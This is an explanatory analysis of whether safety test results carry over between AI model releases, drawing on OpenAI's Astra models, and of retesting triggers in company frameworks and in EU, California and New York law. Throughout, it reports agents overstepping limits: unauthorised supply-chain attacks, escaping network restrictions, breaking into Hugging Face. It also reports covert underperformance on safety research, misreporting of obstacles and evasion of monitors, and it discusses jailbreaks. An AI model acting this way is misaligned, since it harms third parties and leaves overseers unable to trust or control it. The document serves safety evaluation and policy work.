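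GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is finished. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said that a developer has to find the line between staying within scope and avoiding laziness when a model "hits friction". RL could easily push a model too far in one direction. An agent that tries another route whenever something blocks it will finish more tasks, but the user may not have authorised some of those routes. If the reward depends only on the finished work, training reinforces authorised and unauthorised routes alike. This is a plausible cause of the scope problem, but OpenAI had not identified the cause when it cancelled the release.

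The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had mixed safety results itself. OpenAI had said that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. But the UK AI Security Institute found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes. Both findings can be right, because routine coding work offers few opportunities for such an attack and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts.

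The evidence that the base stayed the same is fairly good but second-hand. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says OpenAI will use the same base model for future generations of GPT-6 and apply RL that rewards the correct behaviour. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* says OpenAI will keep the "base architecture". That might mean only the network's design, but further RL has to start from trained weights. Both reports draw on the same newspaper article, and neither states that GPT-6 Astra had the same base. OpenAI does refer to large RL runs "for future versions of Astra", some of which it had held back over the summer. This suggests it planned to make later versions by further training the existing model.

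Some coverage mentions the cancellation alongside an incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI attributed the incident to a different model, so it isn't evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Are these faults cheaper to reverse?

A developer might reply that a fault from post-training matters less than one in the base model, because it costs less to undo. The developer still has the base model, and usually the previous finished model, and can go back to either. Post-training can cost a small fraction of what pre-training cost, as with DeepSeek's R1. Replacing a faulty base model would mean paying for pre-training again and then repeating the post-training.

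OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy within hours by changing the model's instructions, and restored the old model in about a day. Emergent misalignment was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour by fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples, which did not have to cover the same subject as the original bad ones.

Faults in a base model aren't always hard to repair. Tice and colleagues greatly changed a base model's tendencies with a little mid-training, but dangerous knowledge is much harder to suppress permanently. How hard a fault is to repair may therefore depend more on whether it is a tendency or a piece of knowledge than on which training stage caused it.

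The reply also depends on the developer noticing the fault. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days because it appeared in ordinary conversations. In Anthropic's experiment, the sabotage continued after a repair that looked successful in chat. An unsuccessful repair could also look successful if the model recognises tests. Finding such faults may take far more work than the training that removes them.

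A rollback also cannot undo what an agent has already done. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal evaluation, so the harm did not depend on a public release. Restoring the old version stops most of the damage from a model that only writes advice, but if a model can use credentials or publish software, some of the damage may be permanent by the time anyone looks at it.

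Going back to an earlier model can also mean giving up improvements. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, but it lost the new model's greater persistence. To keep that persistence and remove the faults, it had to do more training, and post-training a frontier model is no longer a trivial expense.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be the best test of how quickly a developer can repair such a model. It came out seven weeks after the cancellation, which is probably too soon for a large pre-training run begun in response. The timing and lower price fit further RL on the same base, but OpenAI could have started training a new base much earlier. OpenAI also compares the new model's performance with GPT-6 Astra's, not the cancelled version's, so outsiders can't measure how much OpenAI repaired.

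The repair also seems to have been incomplete. According to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI gave for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

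## Which earlier safety results still hold for a new release?

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 four weeks after GPT-5.1, and a developer working at that pace has good reason to reuse earlier safety work. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the company's approach to reducing GPT-5.2's risks as "largely the same" as for the two models before it. The phrase refers to safeguards, not test results. Some outside analysts suspect that GPT-5.2 had a new base. If they are right, OpenAI kept largely the same approach for a new base without announcing that the base had changed.

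### The argument from small differences

The usual case for reusing a dangerous-capability result is simple. The last model scored well below the level at which the developer's safety framework demands stronger safeguards. The new model is only slightly stronger, so it must be below that level too. This works if

S + e + g < T

where S is the old model's score, e is an allowance for ability that the testers failed to draw out, g is the largest plausible gain since that test, and T is the threshold. The argument also assumes that the general tests on which the new model looks "slightly stronger" track the dangerous ability.

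Suppose the threshold on some test is 50 and the old model scored 30 (these numbers are invented). The testers think better prompting and tools might have added 5 points, which leaves a margin of 15. Eight earlier post-training updates raised the score of models built on this base from 12 to 30, never by more than 6 points at a time. If the ninth update adds 6, the new model could reach 41 with better prompting and tools. Even a gain of 12 would bring it only to 47, so the margin is large enough for this update.

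The developer needs that extra room because eight updates is a short record. If large and small gains come in random order, the ninth has a 1 in 9 chance of being the largest so far. Gains also add up, so three updates of 6 points each would take the model from 35 to 53, although none looked large. The developer therefore has to measure gains from the last model it fully tested, which may be several releases back.

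Now suppose the developer has trained a new base and has never run this test on one, so it has no value to use for g. The eight updates can't provide it, because they measure what further training added to the old base. Log-perplexity can't either, because nobody can forecast which abilities will come with a given fall in loss. A gain of 5 points would put the model at 40 and a gain of 25 would put it at 60, and the developer has no basis for choosing between them. Even a result from one earlier new base would help little, because the second gain is as likely as not to exceed the first.

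OpenAI's ratings show how quickly new releases can cross a risk threshold. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and below High in AI self-improvement. In September, GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in cybersecurity, the next level up. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released to reach High in AI self-improvement, according to the system card that thezvi quotes, even though its version number suggests a modest update.

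The lineage of both Astra models is unconfirmed. OpenAI's launch post credits GPT-6 Astra to major investment in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, which is consistent with a new base model but doesn't confirm one. Comparisons between these models can therefore show how much safety results change from one release to the next, but not how much of that change comes from the base model.

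### Dangerous-capability tests

A test result showing that a model can do something dangerous is more likely to hold for a later release than one showing that it can't. If the later release uses the same base, it can probably do the same thing, because post-training rarely removes knowledge for good. A model that fails at a task may still learn to do it with further training, as some of Qu's small models did with reinforcement learning. Results showing a dangerous ability are less likely to hold for a new base, since the developer may have filtered the pre-training data differently. It would still be prudent to assume that the new model has its predecessor's dangerous abilities until tests show otherwise.

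Testers can also disagree about whether a model is "only slightly stronger". thezvi notes that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's High-level biology tests and slightly better on the Critical-level ones. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised the tests and made less effort. It may also have refused more often, although OpenAI tries to allow for this by counting refusals as successes when it estimates an upper bound. A developer can't rely on a small difference in scores when testers disagree about its size and even its direction.

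The origin of OpenAI's everyday chat model, called just GPT-6.2, is better documented. Mynavi News' *ChatGPTに「GPT-6.2」が登場。画像理解やWeb検索、複雑な指示への追従性を強化* (2026) describes it as GPT-6.2 Sol optimised for conversation. But Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that it meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Sol does not. Training for conversation is unlikely to have added that ability. OpenAI may have applied Astra's rating as a precaution, or the report may be wrong.

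### Refusals and jailbreaks

Refusal rates can change a lot without a new model name. OpenAI measured how often its models responded safely to difficult requests involving violent wrongdoing. The rate was 90.1% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 91.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant. GPT-5.5 Instant's May update raised it to 95.9%, cutting the failure rate by more than half, and its June update raised it to 96.7%. OpenAI probably changed only the post-training in these updates. If so, post-training alone raised the rate more in May than the change from GPT-5.3 Instant to GPT-5.5 Instant did.

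A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusal training. OpenAI reported before the launch that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests were written by attacker models instructed to beat earlier GPT models. This may explain some of the gap.

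Suppose two models are each vulnerable to 10% of all possible attacks, but their vulnerabilities are unrelated. If testers collect only attacks that worked on the old model, the old model will refuse none of them and the new model will refuse 90%. The new model will look far safer even though both are equally vulnerable. This bias could be especially large when the new release has a new base model, because its weaknesses may have less in common with the old model's.

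OpenAI took half of its fixed prompts from an attacker it had not used to generate training data. This guards against a model having learned the test, but those prompts still target older models. An attacker that adapts to the model being tested is a better check, and GPT-6 Astra also did better than earlier models against adaptive attackers that could change tactics over several turns. In a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts to plant a malicious instruction would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Astra's improvement is therefore probably real, though the 91.5% figure may exaggerate it.

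OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance, which had improved earlier, regressed in both GPT-6.2 models. It adjusted their refusal boundaries in response, but thezvi says this only partly solved the problem. Geekweek reports that the chat version resists jailbreaks better but makes slightly more unnecessary refusals, and that it does slightly worse than GPT-6 Sol on extremist requests that combine text and images.

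Testers can replay an old jailbreak against any model, because it is only text. A plain-language trick, such as a role-play, may work on two different base models if their post-training was similar. A meaningless string that an attacker found by searching one network's probabilities should be less likely to work on a different base model. An attack that worked on the old model is worth trying on the new one, but an attack's failure on the old model is weak evidence that the new one will resist it.

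### Alignment tests

The argument from small differences doesn't apply to behaviour at all. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with 6,000 examples, without making it any more capable. A model's behaviour can also improve on most tests and get worse on a closely related one, as it did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
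| Tried to get round a warning or access error | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted, off-limits target during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful outcome in a realistic office task | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask for approval | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
| Completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in simulation (UK AI Security Institute) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

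The last row comes from Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* and the rest from OpenAI. OpenAI built the first two tests after it finished training Astra and did not create training tasks to match the third, so Astra can't simply have memorised the right behaviour. The first three rows show results at maximum reasoning effort. In its launch post, OpenAI gives 48% rather than 55.4% for Sol's out-of-scope attacks, possibly because it used a different effort level.

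The UK institute's result shows that a good score on one test of scope is weak evidence of a good score on another. Results also depend on how the instructions are worded. In one set of runs, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 cases when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The two office-task rows show that a safeguard's benefit doesn't carry over either. Telling Sol when to ask for approval cut its rate of harmful outcomes by 57%. The same reduction would have brought Astra's rate down to about 1.4%, but the measured rate was 3.0%, barely better than without the instructions.

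A new model's greater awareness of being tested makes its scores harder to compare with the old model's. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when OpenAI excluded those cases, so awareness expressed in the reasoning can't explain the improvement. In Apollo Research's tests, 50.6% of Astra's samples at maximum effort mentioned being evaluated, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

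OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they would be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. An alignment test may therefore rank two models correctly even when neither score is a good estimate of how often the model misbehaves. But OpenAI warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to recognise as artificial. Developers may then have to rebuild an old test rather than rerun it.

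### Probes and other interpretability tools

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. At a chosen layer, that activity is a list of numbers h, and the probe calculates w · h + b. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, so that a high result suggests deception.

There is no reason to expect a probe trained on one base model to work on another. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and the probe has weights w = (2, −1, 0) and bias b = 0. If a deceptive answer produces the activity (3, 1, 5), the probe outputs 5. A second network might hold the same information with its neurons in a different order, giving the activity (1, 5, 3). The probe would then output −3 and classify the answer as honest. Two base models that started from separate random weights differ in much more than neuron order, and may have different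 numbers of neurons.

A probe is much more likely to keep working after further post-training on the same base model than after a switch to a new one. Wang and colleagues tracked a misalignment feature in GPT-4o through fine-tuning, which suggests that some features keep their internal meaning. Du and colleagues trained their sparse autoencoder on all the checkpoints together, so their work is not evidence that a tool trained only on an earlier checkpoint would keep working.

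A developer can reuse the old probe's labelled examples and training method to train a new probe on a new base model. It could also try to learn a mapping from the new model's activations to the old model's, so that the old probe can still be used. But it would need labelled examples to check that mapping, and it could use those to train a new probe instead. Leaving the old probe in place is dangerous because a probe that has stopped working can produce the same low scores as a working probe on a model that behaves well.

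OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. Developers who adopt it will probably have to rebuild part of their monitoring whenever they change the base model.

### Chain-of-thought monitors

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another language model that reads the first model's reasoning, so a developer can connect it to a new release without retraining. However, it may be less accurate on the new model. OpenAI scores monitors by multiplying the share of target cases they catch by the share of other cases they correctly clear. For example, a monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. In OpenAI's tests, the same monitor scored lower on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

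Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, and more often wrote almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, the gap largely closed in three of the test environments but remained in two others. In one of those two, a user's opinion changed Astra's answers to health questions, but its chain of thought contained what looked like an independent justification.

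Astra can also control how it writes its reasoning. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. A monitor that worked well on GPT-5.5 may have done so because that model was almost unable to disguise its reasoning.

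It is unclear how much of Astra's control over its reasoning came from the base model and how much from post-training. OpenAI found that this control increased during reinforcement learning, more than in previous models, so post-training contributed. The increase went with a greater ability to solve problems without writing anything down, which may depend on the base model. OpenAI is fairly confident that its grading put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that the network's architecture was not responsible.

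Monitors that can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning are more reliable. When OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage internal services, a specialised monitor with the full record caught almost all of the successful attempts. OpenAI's production system did less well, and sometimes failed to assign the highest priority, which pages the security team. GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitors better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests, according to thezvi, though monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

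### Why early tests can understate a new base

A developer wants to know early whether a new base model is dangerous, but at that point most of the post-training that would bring out its abilities hasn't been done yet. For example, OpenAI later got far more out of GPT-5.5's base than it had out of GPT-4.5's, though the two have similar log-perplexity. Tests of GPT-4.5 in early 2025 would therefore have badly understated what such a base could become.

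The same problem would arise in the invented example if the new base scored 33 after a short round of post-training, 3 points more than the old model. The old base gained 18 points from its eight updates. If the new one gained as much, it would reach 51 and cross the threshold, although the difference seemed small in the first test.

The harness may also suit the old model better, and the wrong settings can hide much of a model's ability, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Time is another constraint for outside testers. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could read its chain of thought on two of them.

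One advantage of testing early versions is that they may not yet have learned to refuse requests. A developer could therefore test the new base after brief post-training aimed only at making it useful, then test the finished model again. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and from there to public release. These reviews would help only if testers looked for new abilities each time instead of citing the earlier result.

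### Failures that no existing test covers

Reusing old results also requires that someone tested for the right thing. OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6 Astra did worse on safety research, where it invented obstacles and abandoned working solutions. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes their follow-up experiment, in which they gave Astra matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

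Before the launch, the UK AI Security Institute had looked for sabotage of safety research and found none. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour, and most of the relevant reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. Researchers noticed only because their projects kept stalling. A result that held for Sol would not have held for Astra, and a new test on almost the same subject also missed the problem.

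The behaviour may not be strategic. OpenAI's Marcus Williams thinks a simpler explanation is that the model treats such tasks as questionable but avoids refusing openly. If so, safety training may be the cause, and the behaviour isn't evidence of a new base model. The behaviour could still distort dangerous-capability tests, which often involve tasks that look questionable.

Existing tests can also fail to detect stronger abilities once models reach the maximum score. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, so that test can't show whether the next model is better at hacking. A developer with a new base model needs harder tests and some open-ended searching. OpenAI now has auditor agents that repeatedly change a task to look for misbehaviour. They have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. OpenAI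 turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models.

### Which tests to repeat

The table below shows which tests a developer should repeat for each of the five kinds of release. Entries marked E rest mainly on published results, and those marked J rest mainly on judgement. The evidence is best for changes to a known base. For example, O'Brien and colleagues undid a safeguard with ordinary Wikipedia text, and Tice and colleagues changed a model's tendencies with a billion tokens of mid-training. Most of the first row is judgement, because the lineage of the OpenAI models is unconfirmed and their post-training also changed.

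| Release | Dangerous capabilities | Refusals and jailbreaks | Alignment | Probes | Chain-of-thought monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New pre-train | All, both early and after post-training (J) | All, with new adaptive attacks (J) | All, plus a search for new failures (J) | Train again (E) | Measure again at every effort level (J) |
| Mid-training | All in fields the new data covers, and others where the margin is thin (J) | All (E) | All (E) | Check on labelled examples (J) | Measure again (J) |
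| New post-training | All, unless the margin comfortably exceeds past gains (J) | All (E) | All (E) | Check on labelled examples (J) | Measure again (E) |
| Distilled model | All, including anything the teacher can do (E) | All (J) | All, plus the teacher's known faults (E) | Check if the base is the same, otherwise train again (J) | Measure again (J) |
| Changed harness or reasoning budget | Those that involve tools or long tasks (E) | Those that the new tools or instructions could affect (J) | Those that involve tools or approval rules (E) | Spot-check (J) | Measure again at the new effort level (E) |

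## When do safety frameworks and laws require new testing?

No law or company policy requires every test in that table. The triggers in a developer's safety framework and in the laws that apply to it determine what it must retest. A trigger can be a new model, a multiple of training compute, a period of time or a measured gain in ability. Since 2023, the leading companies have moved from compute multiples towards judgements about capability, while lawmakers have adopted compute thresholds.

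### The old compute triggers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind first based their testing rules on effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient methods. A developer that uses twice as much compute and a method twice as efficient has raised its effective compute fourfold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from the same year, required them after a fourfold rise, even in the middle of a training run. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

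By version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) used the fourfold rule as a screening step. Anthropic compared each model with the last fully assessed model. It ran a new full assessment if automated tests in risky areas showed a gain equivalent to a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had built up. Otherwise the policy required no further testing.

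A trigger like this depends heavily on how the developer measures effective compute. The 2023 policy suggested tracking it with a measure such as loss. A trigger based on loss would have missed most of the progress OpenAI made with reasoning models, because its base models' log-perplexity hardly changed in those years. A trigger based on test scores would probably have caught it, since Epoch AI's central estimate of the gain from reasoning training is well over the fourfold limit. But the estimates varied so widely between tests that the choice of test could decide whether a full assessment took place.

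Anthropic measured fine-tuning in months because it had no good way to convert the resulting gains into an equivalent amount of compute. This calendar rule was crude, but it limited how many small updates could accumulate between full assessments.

### What the companies use now

Anthropic replaced both triggers in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy took effect. It now assesses its models together in Risk Reports that it publishes every three to six months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it has to explain how the new model changes the analysis.

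thezvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. It had already reached version 3.4 by July, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The flexibility has a real advantage, since a Risk Report can cover a model that is in use inside the company but not on sale. The old policy's fixed rules were easier for outsiders to check.

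Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) cites the company's experience with previous models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. Among the limitations, it lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. This limitation matters most for a much larger new base model, where experience with the old one is least informative.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has no compute multiple and no calendar. It applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards reports don't address. The examples it gives are:

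- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- any agent, including one used only inside the company, that substantially extends the frontier of capability
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights
- an incremental update or distilled model with an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, decides unclear cases. According to a footnote, a model fine-tuned or distilled from one below the High threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to believe the new model's capability has increased significantly.

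OpenAI says that advances in reasoning let it improve models with less training than before, so it releases them more often. It therefore relies on quick automated tests and occasional, slower investigations by experts. This is sensible if the automated tests are good. But the footnote's presumption could mislead OpenAI about a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's tests found had reached High in AI self-improvement when GPT-6 Astra had not. If GPT-6.2 Astra was only a further-trained version of GPT-6 Astra, its ancestry would have suggested that it needed no extra safeguards in that area.

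Google DeepMind's third framework, published in September 2025, comes closest to distinguishing a new model from an update. It calls for a risk assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The framework doesn't define a new model by its base, so Google could treat a mid-trained base as either a new model or a later version.

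| Company | Original compute trigger | Later trigger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 2 times | A plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards don't cover |
| Anthropic | 4 times, plus regular tests for fine-tuning gains | Risk Reports every three to six months, plus an explanation for a significantly more capable model |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times, plus regular tests for fine-tuning gains | A new frontier model, or a material gain in a later version |

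OpenAI has since added triggers that apply during training. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. When it concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the activity it covers, so applying it to every model would take a lot of compute.

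OpenAI announced in the same post that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. Under that rule, new post-training of an old base would need new safety work even if the developer didn't release the resulting model.

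### The EU's definition of a model

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must do more, including testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

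Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Anything the provider, or another company acting on its behalf, later does to the model counts as part of the same model, whether before or after release. The provider must assess the risks and keep the documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle.

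The Commission's definition of a model does not depend on product names. If GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 all had GPT-4o's base, they count as one model, but if GPT-5.2 had a new base, it was the first version of a new model.

Whether a model has a new base could affect when the EU AI Act applies to it. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the guidelines apply this deadline to such models throughout their lifecycle. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so on a literal reading, later models built on its base would also have until 2027, while a new base released in December 2025 would have had to comply at once. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Which base a model uses may therefore have legal consequences even when it is not publicly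 confirmed, although the Commission can demand the information.

A model can also enter the systemic-risk group through post-training. The Commission's rough formula for a dense network's training compute is 6 times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. With the 49 billion active parameters of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and its 33 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Post-training that used about 3% as much compute would bring the total above it. The provider would then have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model would exceed the threshold, which could be before training ended.

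Whether V4-Pro crosses the threshold may therefore depend on what counts as training compute. The guidelines include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples that the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 answers and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. By the same reasoning, failed attempts in reinforcement learning should count too. But a developer may exclude the compute it used to train reward models or the teachers in distillation. Most of V4's reinforcement learning went into its specialist teachers, so DeepSeek could exclude much of the compute that gave the final model its abilities. The guidelines also accept an estimate with a 30% margin of error, which is far larger than V4-Pro's distance from the threshold.

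### When another company modifies the model

The Commission applies a different rule to an outside company that modifies a model without acting for the original provider. As a rough test, that company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, it has used 7 × 10^25 in total and still has the same model. If an outside company independently does that reinforcement learning instead, it becomes a provider, because it has used 40% of the original compute, which is above the one-third threshold of about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

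The base model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the modified model is presumed to carry systemic risk too. The outside company has to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for models with systemic risk. Its ordinary documentation only has to cover the changes and the new training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

The original developer may have kept its training compute secret. If the outside company can't estimate the figure, it has to use a third of 10^25 instead, or about 0.33 × 10^25. That makes the rule stricter for a company that knows less:

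| Compute added to the 5 × 10^25 base | Original developer | Outside company that knows the base's compute | Outside company that can't estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × 10^25 | Same model | Not a provider | Not a provider |
| 1 × 10^25 | Same model | Not a provider | Provider |
| 2 × 10^25 | Same model | Provider | Provider |

The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It also reasoned that the original provider can't be expected to foresee how such a large modification by someone else would change the risk. Both reasons are fair, but one third is a very high threshold. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 for 5.5% of the cost of the base model. If an outside company had done that work, it would not have become a provider under this test, despite the large gain in reasoning ability.

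The rule may also not cover a series of modifications. Suppose one company adds 1.5 × 10^25 operations to the example base and a second adds another 1.5 × 10^25 to the result. The first addition equals 30% of the base's original compute, and the second equals 23% of the new total. Neither exceeds the one-third threshold, although together they equal 60% of the original compute. The guidelines have no rule for adding up such changes.

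The Commission says few modifications would meet the test yet and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It treats the one-third figure as an indication of a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so it could find such a change below that threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the act. The Commission says it will revise the guidelines as technology and experience require.

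### What the original developer still owes

The original developer isn't exempt from testing a model again just because it legally counts as the same model. The details are in the Code of Practice, which providers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI follows the code, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as the public summary of safety procedures that the code requires.

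Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before a model first goes on the market and write a Model Report that justifies accepting the remaining risk. They also run lighter tests during the model's life at trigger points they choose, which can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development or the tools available to the model.

A company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to think the justification no longer holds. The code's examples include a material change in the model's abilities or tendencies through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. If the company made the change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment and report before releasing the changed model. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

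In the worked example, the original developer's 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning therefore do not create a new model, but they almost certainly require a new risk assessment. A much smaller run could also require one if it made the model materially more capable or more deceptive. A run of any size that changed neither the model's risks nor the evidence about them would not.

OpenAI says it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk may no longer apply. If these conditions were specific, they could be the most useful trigger for new testing. For example, OpenAI could write that its justification for one base model expires when the company switches to another. But the public summary doesn't give the conditions for particular models, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has written any such condition.

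The code also lets companies do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must not know of any differences, such as in architecture, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk. A lightly updated model could meet this standard, but it would usually be hard for a new base model to do so, because developers train new base models mostly to get higher scores.

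### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", meaning foundation models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. This threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The operations counted include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer.

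The example model, trained with 7 × 10^25 operations, is therefore not a frontier model under California law. If its developer added 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would become a frontier model without any new pre-training.

California's law defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model would probably not count. The law has no equivalent of the one-third rule, so even a company that made an enormous change to another developer's model, adding 5 × 10^25 operations, could have no duties under it.

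A frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million also has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as the report.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. Developers also have to follow those frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. This gives some legal force to testing triggers that companies originally wrote for themselves. It also gives companies a reason to write vague triggers, because a promise to test after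 a significant change is harder to break than a promise to test at every fourfold rise in compute.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows the California law. It uses the same 10^26 threshold and requires the same kind of report for new and substantially modified models. Both laws therefore treat a new base model and heavy post-training alike once a model is above the threshold.

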